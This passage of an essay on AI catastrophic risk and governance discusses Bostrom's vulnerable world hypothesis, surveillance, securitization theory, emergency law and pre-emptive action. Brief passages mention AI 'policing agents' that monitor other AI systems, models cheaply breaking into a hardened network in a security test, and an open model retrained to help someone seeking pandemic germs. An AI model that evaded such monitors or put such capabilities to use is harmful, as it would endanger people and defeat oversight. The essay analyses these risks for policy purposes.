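Bostrom defines devastation as something well short of extinction: an event that kills at least 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but does not rely on it, because he thinks a smaller disaster would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance. He writes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would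 presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

The argument therefore weighs one harm against another and does not depend on existential risk being different in kind from other catastrophes. If it works, it works equally well for a pandemic that killed two billion people and left the rest to rebuild. Someone who thinks existential risk changes which rules apply needs a different argument.

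Bostrom's argument for surveillance also does not cover the best-known danger from AI. In a note, he classes a race to build superintelligent machines as a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Filming ordinary citizens would not change that choice. Bostrom finds it "less clear how domestic surveillance could help" with Type-2a problems in general. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. But the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people, and he thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would make Type-2a problems worse. He proposes global governance as the remedy.

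The misuse of AI by individuals fits Type-1 better. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that anyone can then use and modify the model without oversight, and that nobody can recall it. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic germs. If a future model could guide a novice through the whole process, the world would be close to Bostrom's scenario of a germ that a few people could make. But fairly few companies decide whether to release the most capable models, and a government could regulate those decisions long before it had any reason to make everyone wear a camera.

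Surveillance could also target AI systems. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of AI "policing agents" that would monitor other AI systems in real time and intervene when their behaviour crossed a preset threshold. It also warns that abnormal behaviour is hard to define in such opaque systems, and that the monitors could become new instruments of control. Even so, this would restrict liberty much less than the Panopticon. It would still intrude on people's lives, because anyone who monitors an AI agent may see the letters and bank account it handles for its user.

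### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he responds to the claim that guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that one person working alone could not kill more people than one could have 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none. The most destructive weapons still needed large teams.

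In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen gives a reason not to find this very reassuring. New weapons often come from new understanding, and people without that understanding cannot foresee them. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." A chart of explosive power up to 1944 would have supported him. By 2026 Nielsen was more worried, because he expected superintelligent AI to find dangerous technologies ten or a hundred times faster than people have. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, in which models cheaply broke into a hardened network, comes closer to the kind of evidence Hanson asked for, though it measures break-ins, not deaths.

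The reply shows that Hanson's missing trend cannot rule out a black ball, but not that one exists. Nielsen himself says nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all the technologies people might ever invent. He suggests asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether it is vulnerable. That question is more useful for policy, because a government can respond to a moderate danger with moderate measures and strengthen them as evidence comes in.

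Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". If people design institutions around extreme and unlikely scenarios, they have to weigh the scenarios that call for more government against equally extreme ones that call for less, which he thinks may be very hard. He accepts that Bostrom may look for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance, but says somebody should look for unfamiliar dangers too. Bostrom could answer that he never claimed to have completed the comparison, but until somebody does, the hypothesis cannot justify building anything as drastic as the Panopticon.

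### Could defences replace surveillance?

Some critics of Bostrom's argument prefer protective technologies to mass surveillance. Cheap vaccines, better masks and filtered air could make an engineered germ far less deadly. They argue that faster technological progress could make the world safer by bringing these protections sooner.

This does not quite contradict Bostrom, who says that a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. A world with good enough defences against a germ would not be vulnerable to it. The disagreement is over how often such defences will exist and whether they will arrive in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is pessimistic. It argues that an engineered germ spreads during the long time it takes to develop a cure, and that someone attacking a power grid has to find only one weakness while the defenders have to fix them all.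 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions one study which suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Even after a defence is invented, it has to work everywhere, while an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place.

Nielsen's comparison with fire makes the defensive approach look more practical. People build with fire-resistant materials, install alarms and enforce building codes rather than trying to make safe matches. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or about $940 per person, almost seven times the supposed price of a freedom tag. Rich countries, at least, can pay for expensive protection that leaves people free. Filtered air is the closest equivalent for germs, because it works even when nobody knows which germ to expect. Nobody has an equivalent for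 easy nukes, so defences cannot replace surveillance in every case Bostrom describes.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Ćirković, proposes that researchers map how technologies depend on one another before developing them, find the branches likely to lead to Bostrom's black balls, and decide which to leave alone. Ćirković compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part of the car. But a good map of the most dangerous inventions would also be very useful to someone who wanted to build one of them, which is the same problem that defeated Szilard in Bostrom's story.

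### Would the watchers be more dangerous than the watched?

Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to stop. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilization. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

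A novel is weak evidence for this, although persecution plausibly makes some people want revenge. If Bostrom is right that halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk only slightly, doubling the number should not raise the risk much either. The risk of provoking revenge is a better argument against brutal policing than against surveillance itself.

The risk of permanent tyranny is a more serious objection. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argued that totalitarian regimes are most at risk when power passes to a new leader. As long as freer countries exist, such a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith in the system. Caplan concluded that any movement towards world government is the great political danger, because it would remove the example of freer countries. Bostrom's two remedies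 together would remove both checks on a bad regime, because surveillance would prevent a revolt from within and global governance would leave no free country outside.

Hanson, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, adds that such a government might do harm even if it is well run. He had long worried that a world government might decay or forbid people to settle other planets, but then realized he had overlooked a worse possibility, a competent government with bad values.

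Bostrom sees much of this danger. He warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress". He also says his argument supports only narrow powers to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. But officials could use the same cameras to detect both bomb-making and opposition meetings. A law can limit what officials do with the recordings only if other people can enforce it against them.

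*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) considers the benefits and drawbacks of surveillance under a set of assumptions, then relaxes them one by one. Brewer concludes that watching everyone in real time is not a good idea as things stand. Dropping even one favourable assumption can greatly weaken the case for it. If a few countries don't take part, an attacker can work there, and the people under surveillance will have given up their privacy for much less protection.

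Nielsen observes that safety in aviation, nuclear power and public health already depends on surveillance. He asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would protect liberty without relying on anyone's good intentions. DNA companies, for example, could use encryption to check orders for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of what their customers send. He says nobody yet knows how to build such surveillance for a whole society, so a government that built the Panopticon now would have to rely on trusted authorities, which Nielsen calls a recipe for authoritarianism.

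## Is the case for AI risk familiar security rhetoric?

A government that wanted to make everyone wear a camera would first have to convince the public that the danger was real and that ordinary policing could not deal with it. Governments have made such arguments before, sometimes about dangers that did not exist, and several scholars see the same pattern in warnings about AI. They describe it with a theory that political scientists in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s.

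### How an issue becomes a security matter

Many progressive scholars in the 1980s wanted governments to treat pollution, poverty and migration as security problems. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver doubted that this was always an improvement. The word "security" still suggests attack and defence, and it gives the state the leading role. A government that treats pollution as an attack may look for an enemy even when the pollution comes from its own citizens' cars.

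Wæver describes "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, like making a bet or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security problem thereby claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. The people in power decide when to make this claim, so they can easily make it for their own benefit. Wæver compares opposing them to playing a game against someone who can change the rules at any time.

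Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their account shares three parts with a security justification: a threat, an exceptional measure and something to protect, which they call the referent object. It adds a speaker and an audience. In the case for invading Iraq, the speakers were President Bush and his advisers, and the audience was Congress and the American public.

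The speaker's claim is only an attempt until the audience accepts it. Acceptance brings support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase from the book that E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes. A security justification is therefore what the speaker says, while securitization also requires people to believe it. (In this theory, an "existential threat" is a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, such as a government or a national culture. It need not involve human extinction.)

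Wæver and his co-authors usually prefer desecuritization, which means returning an issue to normal politics, where people can argue openly and compromise. According to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, their book calls this "preferable in the abstract". The preference isn't absolute, because calling something a security matter can mobilize people and money quickly, which a country under invasion needs.

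McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, finds the securitization framework too narrow, partly because it concentrates on what powerful people say and the moment they say it. AI illustrates the problem, because many of the people who warn about it are scientists with no power to set policy, and an agency can put computer chips on an export-control list without anyone making a speech.

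### Humanity as the thing to be protected

Wæver originally insisted that the concept of security refers to the state, and called "global security" an unclear term. In *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) later discussed macrosecuritization, which is securitization where the thing to be protected is larger than a state. In the Cold War, for instance, each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and governments presented local conflicts as part of that struggle.

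States can easily present each other as threats, but humanity is harder to unite because it has no rival group. AI might be an exception if people came to see the machines themselves as the enemy.

In 2012 the political scientist Olaf Corry added a distinction between threats and risks. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that could make harm possible later, such as a badly maintained dam. Treating an issue as a threat leads to different policies than treating it as a risk, and both approaches differ from normal politics.

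| How a speaker presents AI | Typical claim | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| As a threat | A hostile power will use AI to destroy us | Stop it, in secret and outside the ordinary rules if necessary |
| As a risk | Future models may have dangerous abilities | Test them, monitor them and leave safety margins |
| As normal politics | AI has benefits and costs that people value differently | Bargain over the trade-offs |

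Appeals to risk can justify more than appeals to threat, even though risk sounds milder. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that a government which guards against risks may try to control every condition from which a threat could grow. They cite Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic example. Risk also has no clear end point like an enemy's surrender, which may end a threat.

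### What American officials and experts say about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied these distinctions to 25 American "speech acts", including official reports, executive orders, expert statements and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 thematic codes and counted how often they used each one. "Security" was the most common with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "control" with 659, "militarization" with 575 and "regulation" with 457, while "threat" had only 383.

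They also counted how often two codes occurred together.

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

"Regulation" occurred with "risk" about nine times as often as with "threat". "Militarization" occurred 18 times with "adversary" and never with "catastrophic". In these texts, people who wrote about catastrophe tended to write about control and regulation, while military language appeared alongside discussion of enemies. This is modest evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe lead directly to militarization.

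Government bodies differed sharply in how they wrote about AI. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3 percent of all codings and "militarization" 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3 percent and "militarization" 10.7 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in that report. A body's official task seems to influence its language. The researchers also suspected that the first Trump administration favoured talk of threats and the Biden administration talk of risks, but they found too few documents to be sure.

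Most of the scientific and technical organizations spoke about humanity as a whole. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of catastrophic risks to humanity but asked for research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this as a risk-based approach. They class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 as threat-based. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

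The second classification is doubtful. The sentence contains no reference to an enemy and no proposal for anything that ordinary law forbids, so it is a warning but not yet a security justification. With only 25 texts, a few doubtful classifications could change the overall result.

The study is also limited to one country and to texts up to 2024. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the high counts for "security" and "risk" partly result from the search. Long reports also affect the counts much more than short statements do. Most importantly, the counts cannot show whether audiences accepted what speakers said.

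Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, prefer to manage AI through ordinary policy where possible. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, much as makers of medicines and aircraft must report to regulators. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think AI would probably have to be securitized before a government could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. That isn't obvious, since governments license and inspect every nuclear power station under ordinary law.

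### Who speaks for humanity?

Voters or a constitution can authorize a president to speak for a country, but nobody has that authority for humanity. Hobson and Corry, responding to an article by the political scientist Nathan Sears, fear that this lets powerful states pass off their own interests as everyone's. They point to a long record of violence in the name of civilization, often against people whom those invoking it did not consider fully human. They also doubt that the habits of national security, such as looking for enemies and suspending rules, will disappear just because the aim is now to protect the human species.

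Extinction would kill everyone, so someone who warns of it speaks for a shared interest. But people who want to survive may still disagree about the remedy. A worldwide halt to advanced AI might do little harm to a person who lives near a good hospital, but great harm to one who has no doctor and relies on an AI system for medical advice. Hobson and Corry's objection therefore applies more strongly to those who choose the remedy than to those who warn of extinction.

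### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the values behind the concept of existential risk. They argue that the most influential work in the field takes a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that there is value in moving beyond the present human form, that we should maximize total well-being, and that effects on the far future usually matter most. Bostrom's definition of existential risk reflects this approach, because under it a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

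Few people seem to hold these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of views to which the second belief belongs. Members of the World Transhumanist Association support the first belief, and 90 percent of the 760 members surveyed in 2007 were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true, but they argue that it is risky to rely on one minority's values when deciding what everyone must give up.

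This is a good objection to using maxipok as a basis for public policy. It has less force against someone who fears that AI will kill the eight billion people now alive, because those deaths would be wrong on nearly every moral view. Cremer and Kemp accept this much, and recommend studying the chance of extinction separately from which futures would be good.

Cremer and Kemp also worry about dangerous remedies. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to disaster by using emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. That finding calls for some caution,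 since governments may use more emergency powers because many people are already dying.

Cremer and Kemp think researchers too readily assume that nobody can stop a dangerous technology. They say a 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on it. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge proposed measures, because the people who will bear a risk should decide whether to take it, and diverse groups tend to make fewer mistakes. They think such an assembly would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a slightly better chance of a distant utopia.

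Democratic approval is a weaker protection for unpopular minorities. Polls in 1942 found that most Americans supported removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. An assembly might refuse to sacrifice a billion people and still agree to detain a few hundred, so those few hundred would also need a court to protect them.

### An argument that outranks the others

The German political theorist Cord Schmelzle (2020), in *Menschheit als Argument* ("Humanity as an Argument"), asks how politics would change if many people came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that humanity faced a foreseeable and preventable catastrophe.

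When officials cite an ordinary threat, citizens can reply that security is only one value among several. In the 2000s, for example, Germans who opposed the mass storage of telephone and internet records campaigned under the slogan "Freedom instead of fear". That reply is harder to make when the threat is to humanity's survival. Nobody can enjoy freedom, justice or art unless people exist, so survival seems to come before them all.

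Schmelzle expects this argument to narrow debate, because disagreement will look like indifference to extinction, and to help governments expand their powers, because almost any measure will seem proportionate. But a state that claims authority because it protects humanity loses that authority if it seems to be failing, and citizens or other states may then act on their own, for example through sabotage.

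The argument resembles maxipok and has a similar gap. Other values depend on survival, which is a reason to preserve it, but this does not show that every small improvement in the chance of survival outranks those values. People also need food before they can do anything else, yet nobody thinks a government may do whatever it likes to raise the harvest by a tiny amount.

Schmelzle does not want people to play down real dangers. He wants them prevented early enough that emergency powers are never needed, because even justified ones might fatally damage a democracy. His main example is climate change, and other scholars have raised similar concerns about it. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) notes that critics associate security language with secrecy, stronger executive power and the suspension of individual rights, though many government agencies already describe climate change as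 a security issue. Such language makes exceptional measures easier to defend, but it does not always lead to them. Many parliaments have declared a "climate emergency" since 2019, and hardly any of them followed it with emergency rule.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees such talk as a diversion by some of the people who invested large sums in AI companies.

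Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this distraction argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Proponents claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. They conclude from these effects that such talk distracts from present harms.

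The reply is that most of these effects either did not happen or had another cause. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have influence because they are rich and powerful, and tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics also held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose.

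Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with present harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe, so people would spend the same money differently depending on which of the two worries them.

The reply succeeds against the claim that present harms have disappeared from view. It cannot show how much attention they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom's veto is also weak evidence that such talk is harmless, because in that case the people worried about catastrophe lost. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.)

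A company may still gain from warning about its own products, since the warnings make the products sound powerful and the company sound responsible. This is a reason to check the company's claims, and a stronger reason not to let it write the rules. But companies do not always want the risks discussed. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks.

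### Does a familiar form make the claim false?

Some arguments for action on AI have the same elements as earlier alarms, but that does not make them wrong. Churchill's speeches of 1940 had those elements too, and the danger he described was real.

Emergency language is evidence about a threat only if officials use it at different rates for real and imaginary dangers. Suppose we think a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real before we hear officials discuss it. If they use such language for 90 percent of real dangers and 45 percent of imaginary ones, hearing it should raise our estimate to about 18 percent. If they use it equally often for both, our estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should fall only if they use it more often for imaginary dangers. They could, since an official with little proof may rely more heavily on urgency, but anyone making that claim would have to show it.

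Every past warning of human extinction has proved false, and a sceptic might instead appeal to that record. But the record could not have been otherwise, because nobody would be here to count a warning that had come true. The record of warnings about smaller disasters is more informative, and it includes some that proved true as well as some that proved false.

Securitization theory explains how a claim wins acceptance, so it cannot settle whether the danger from AI is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that a successful securitization proves only that someone presented a danger persuasively, not that the danger is real. It does not prove that the danger is imaginary either. Someone could accept everything Wæver says about the misuse of security and still believe that AI will probably kill everyone.

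The critique is much stronger as a guide to how a government should use any new powers. It matters who decides that the danger is great enough to justify them. In 1942 the army both judged the danger and carried out the removal of Japanese Americans, and no outsider could test its claims. With AI, developers hold much of the evidence, so a government that relied on their word would leave the decision partly to companies with money at stake.

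Officials may never be able to announce that AI is safe, so emergency powers justified by AI risk could last indefinitely. This is a reason to give those powers the kind of expiry clause that MacAskill and Assadi propose for treaties, and to require the government to show at each renewal that it still needs them.

The people affected also need an independent review of the decision. A company whose computers the state has seized should be able to challenge the evidence before a judge, in a closed hearing if the details are dangerous. The judge would only have to decide whether good evidence supports this measure against this company, not whether AI will cause human extinction.

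### Treating survival as a security matter

Sears (2020) thought that humanity's survival deserved the priority that states give to their own, and in *Existential Security* he proposed a security policy to protect humankind from dangers of its own making. He argued that the usual approach, national security, could make these dangers worse. His *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* argues that humanity's growing ability to destroy itself is a material revolution in world politics. The danger is more than rhetoric, because nuclear weapons would kill people whether or not anyone had called them a threat.

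In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, Sears examined why great powers have so often failed to act on such dangers. He covered ten cases, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He found that attempts to protect humanity tended to fail when governments came to see the issue as one of national survival. Attempts to address the ozone hole and biological weapons were more successful, at least in part.

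The first case was the control of atomic energy. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and proposed an international authority over all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government treated the other as the greater danger.

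Scholars disagree about how bleak the record is. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) holds that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed, whereas Sears counted efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons as a partial success. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) suggests that states have grown used to nuclear deterrence and find a sense of stability in the routine, even though it endangers them. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in Sears's cases. Intense rivalry may both lead governments to talk about national survival and prevent agreement, in which case changing the language would achieve little.

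### From a shared danger to a national race

People already talk about AI in both ways. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argues that the United States must develop superintelligence before China does. It mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. In the same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as people across most tasks through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

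According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states that expect AI to decide the balance of power will probably spend more, take less care and find it harder to sign agreements. If one of them seemed close to an unbeatable system, another might bomb its data centres first. This would follow the same reasoning as von Neumann's case for attacking the Soviet Union, with the added problem that the race itself might produce the uncontrollable AI that people had feared.

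National security can also work in everyone's favour. A government that fears a terrorist attack may require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and this protects people in other countries too. If American companies guard their models' weights to keep them from China, terrorists will also find it harder to steal them. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly so that fewer countries would want such weapons, and an international ban followed in 1972. (The Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly expanded its own programme, so the example is less encouraging than it first appears.)

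The effect depends largely on whether a government fears the technology itself or a rival getting it first. If it fears the technology, it has a reason to cooperate with other states in the same danger. If it mainly fears the rival, almost any safety measure that slows its own work looks like a concession.

Such a race can also continue after the rival has dropped out. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July.

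## Could catastrophic stakes justify acting on intentions alone?

The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb responded by building their own. A government that fears what someone intends to do with AI might go further and attack a country, close a company, imprison a person or delete an AI system before any of them has done harm. If the target is a person, international law limits what the government may do, even in an emergency.

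### What a state may suspend in an emergency

More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. Article 4 lets them temporarily suspend some of the rights it protects in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". A state that does this must officially proclaim the emergency and tell the other members which rights it has suspended and why. Britain did so in December 2001, when it began detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial.

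Article 4 also lists rights that no emergency can suspend, including freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explains in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) that rights are on this list for different reasons. The ban on torture is there partly because international law binds every state to it in all circumstances, while freedom of thought is there because "it can never become necessary" to suspend it.

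This is partly a factual claim, and someone who fears extinction might dispute it, because acting against the plan itself might seem necessary when one person's plan could kill everyone. But a state can stop the act without interfering with the thought. The treaty allows limits on how people express their beliefs and where they go, so the police can watch a suspect, keep dangerous materials away from them and arrest them when they begin. Suspending freedom of thought would be necessary only if someone could cause a catastrophe without acting. Human beings always have to act, since nobody can release a virus just by intending to.

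A state may suspend other rights only as far as the situation strictly requires. The UN Human Rights Committee applies this condition to each measure separately, so a state that proves an emergency is real must still show that a particular detention camp is necessary. The committee also considers how long each measure lasts and how much territory it covers. It thinks ordinary limits on movement and assembly are generally enough even in a natural disaster or a major industrial accident.

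The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), a set of non-binding guidelines, place the burden of proof on the state. A measure must be proportionate to the threat, and it isn't necessary if an ordinary measure would be adequate. It must also be directed at an actual or imminent danger, and "an apprehension of potential danger" is not enough.

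Extinction would threaten the life of every nation, so AI risk is clearly grave enough under these rules, but it is hard to show that the threat is imminent. In October 2026 METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, mainly because the models were still limited. A government could regulate AI on that evidence, but it could not suspend anyone's rights because of what later systems might do.

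### Punishment, quarantine and preventive detention

A state can lock people up without punishing them. Punishment condemns a person for a crime. Quarantine separates people who may carry a disease and implies no blame. Preventive detention confines people because of what officials expect them to do.

| | Ground | Is the person to blame? | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | A past crime | Yes | At the end of the sentence |
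| Quarantine | A risk of infecting others | No | When the risk of infection has passed |
| Preventive detention | A predicted crime | Not for the predicted crime | When the person is no longer dangerous, which may be hard to show |

Quarantine has limits too. Swedish authorities confined a man with HIV to a hospital for about a year and a half in total. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for him because the authorities had not shown that milder measures would fail.

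Preventive detention is harder to defend than quarantine because it rests on a prediction about someone's choices. A plotter can still change his mind, whereas an infected person may spread a virus without deciding to. American courts have usually required more than a prediction. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed judges to hold dangerous defendants before trial, calling this regulation rather than punishment. But these defendants already faced serious charges, and a judge needed clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep the public safe. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Court let a state confine a sex offender after his sentence because a mental abnormality made him unable to control his behaviour, which brings his case closer to quarantine. Neither decision covers a sane person who has only made a plan.

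Imprisonment is still imprisonment when a state calls it something else. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that German preventive detention was a penalty, partly because detainees lived in much the same conditions as ordinary prisoners.

The UN Economic and Social Council's guidelines allow detention without charge in an emergency, but never indefinitely, and an independent tribunal must regularly decide whether it is still necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that detainees keep the right to have a court rule without delay on whether their detention is lawful. The United States denied this right to prisoners at Guantánamo Bay for years.

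### Constraints that give way

Someone could argue that states have agreed to too many of these limits. Threshold deontologists think moral constraints can be overridden once the stakes are high enough. On this view, it may be wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but permissible to kill one to save a million. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends the view, compares a constraint to a dam, which holds back water until the level reaches the top. Walzer applies similar reasoning to war in his idea of supreme emergency.

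In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose that torturing an innocent person is wrong if it would save 999 people but permissible if it would save 1,000. One more person in danger doesn't seem important enough to make a grave wrong permissible. The 999 would also have a reason to hope that somebody else fell into danger, because the torture that would save them would then be permissible.

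Defenders reply that many real distinctions have vague boundaries. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but heaps exist. This reply answers the demand for a precise number but doesn't explain why the threshold should be closer to a thousand lives than to a billion.

For extinction, the exact number hardly matters, since eight billion deaths would exceed almost any threshold. The greater difficulty is uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is a million lives and officials compare it with the expected number of lives saved. A measure with a 1 in 8,000 chance of saving everyone now alive would reach the threshold, because

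8,000,000,000 / 8,000 = 1,000,000.

If threshold deontologists also count Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a chance of one in ten billion would be enough to override the constraint. The constraint would then prevent almost nothing, and threshold deontology would have the same problem with tiny probabilities as maxipok.

To avoid this, a threshold deontologist can require separate evidence that the catastrophe is likely and that the measure would probably prevent it. Larger stakes could not make up for missing evidence. "Likely" is another vague threshold, but courts already work with vague standards of proof, such as probable cause.

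### A test for exceptional measures

Human rights law and the record of past emergencies suggest six requirements for an exceptional measure:

- probability: evidence shows that the threat is likely, and not merely possible;
- imminence: the harm is about to happen, or the last chance to prevent it is about to pass;
- effectiveness: the measure would probably prevent the harm or make it much less likely;
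- least harmful means: nothing milder would work;
- reversibility: officials can end the measure and largely undo its effects if the alarm proves false;
- independent review: somebody other than the officials who ordered the measure can examine the evidence and stop it.

Judge Hand's formula lets a graver threat make up for a smaller probability, but under the test here, a measure generally has to meet every requirement. Reversibility is a partial exception, because some emergencies leave only irreversible choices. For example, a police officer may shoot a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd, though nobody can undo the shot. The less reversible the measure, the stronger the evidence should be that it meets the other requirements.

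The wording of the imminence requirement is open to dispute. The UN Economic and Social Council's guidelines require an actual or imminent danger and do not mention a last chance to prevent it. But the main reason for waiting is that better evidence or a milder remedy may become available, and that doesn't justify waiting past the last chance to act. If a terrorist is about to vanish with a stolen virus, the police should act today even if he plans to release it next month. The last chance to prevent an AI catastrophe might similarly come before anyone trains the dangerous system.

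This wording is risky because almost any alarm can satisfy it. Von Neumann believed in 1950 that the time to attack was running out, and the Bush administration said much the same about Iraq. Anyone who claims a last chance is passing should therefore have to show why action in a month or a year would be too late.

Someone independent must also apply the test. Under the guidelines, the government's judgment that a measure is necessary is not conclusive, and the legislature must review that necessity promptly and then at intervals. The law must also set out, before an emergency begins, how to declare one, as Scarry would recommend.

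### Could one state attack another?

In 2002, Bostrom made a case for attacking a country that refused controls on a technology for making self-copying devices. His case meets several of the requirements because he assumed that catastrophe was very likely and that persuasion had failed.

It is more doubtful that such an attack would work. In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that this technology might be hard to regulate because it needs neither rare materials nor large, easily identifiable factories. An attacker might therefore not know what to bomb, or whether the bombs had destroyed everything. Bostrom also warned that two rivals with such technology might each have a reason to strike first. That reason would become stronger if states generally accepted pre-emptive attacks. The states that launched the attack would also be the ones deciding whether it was justified.

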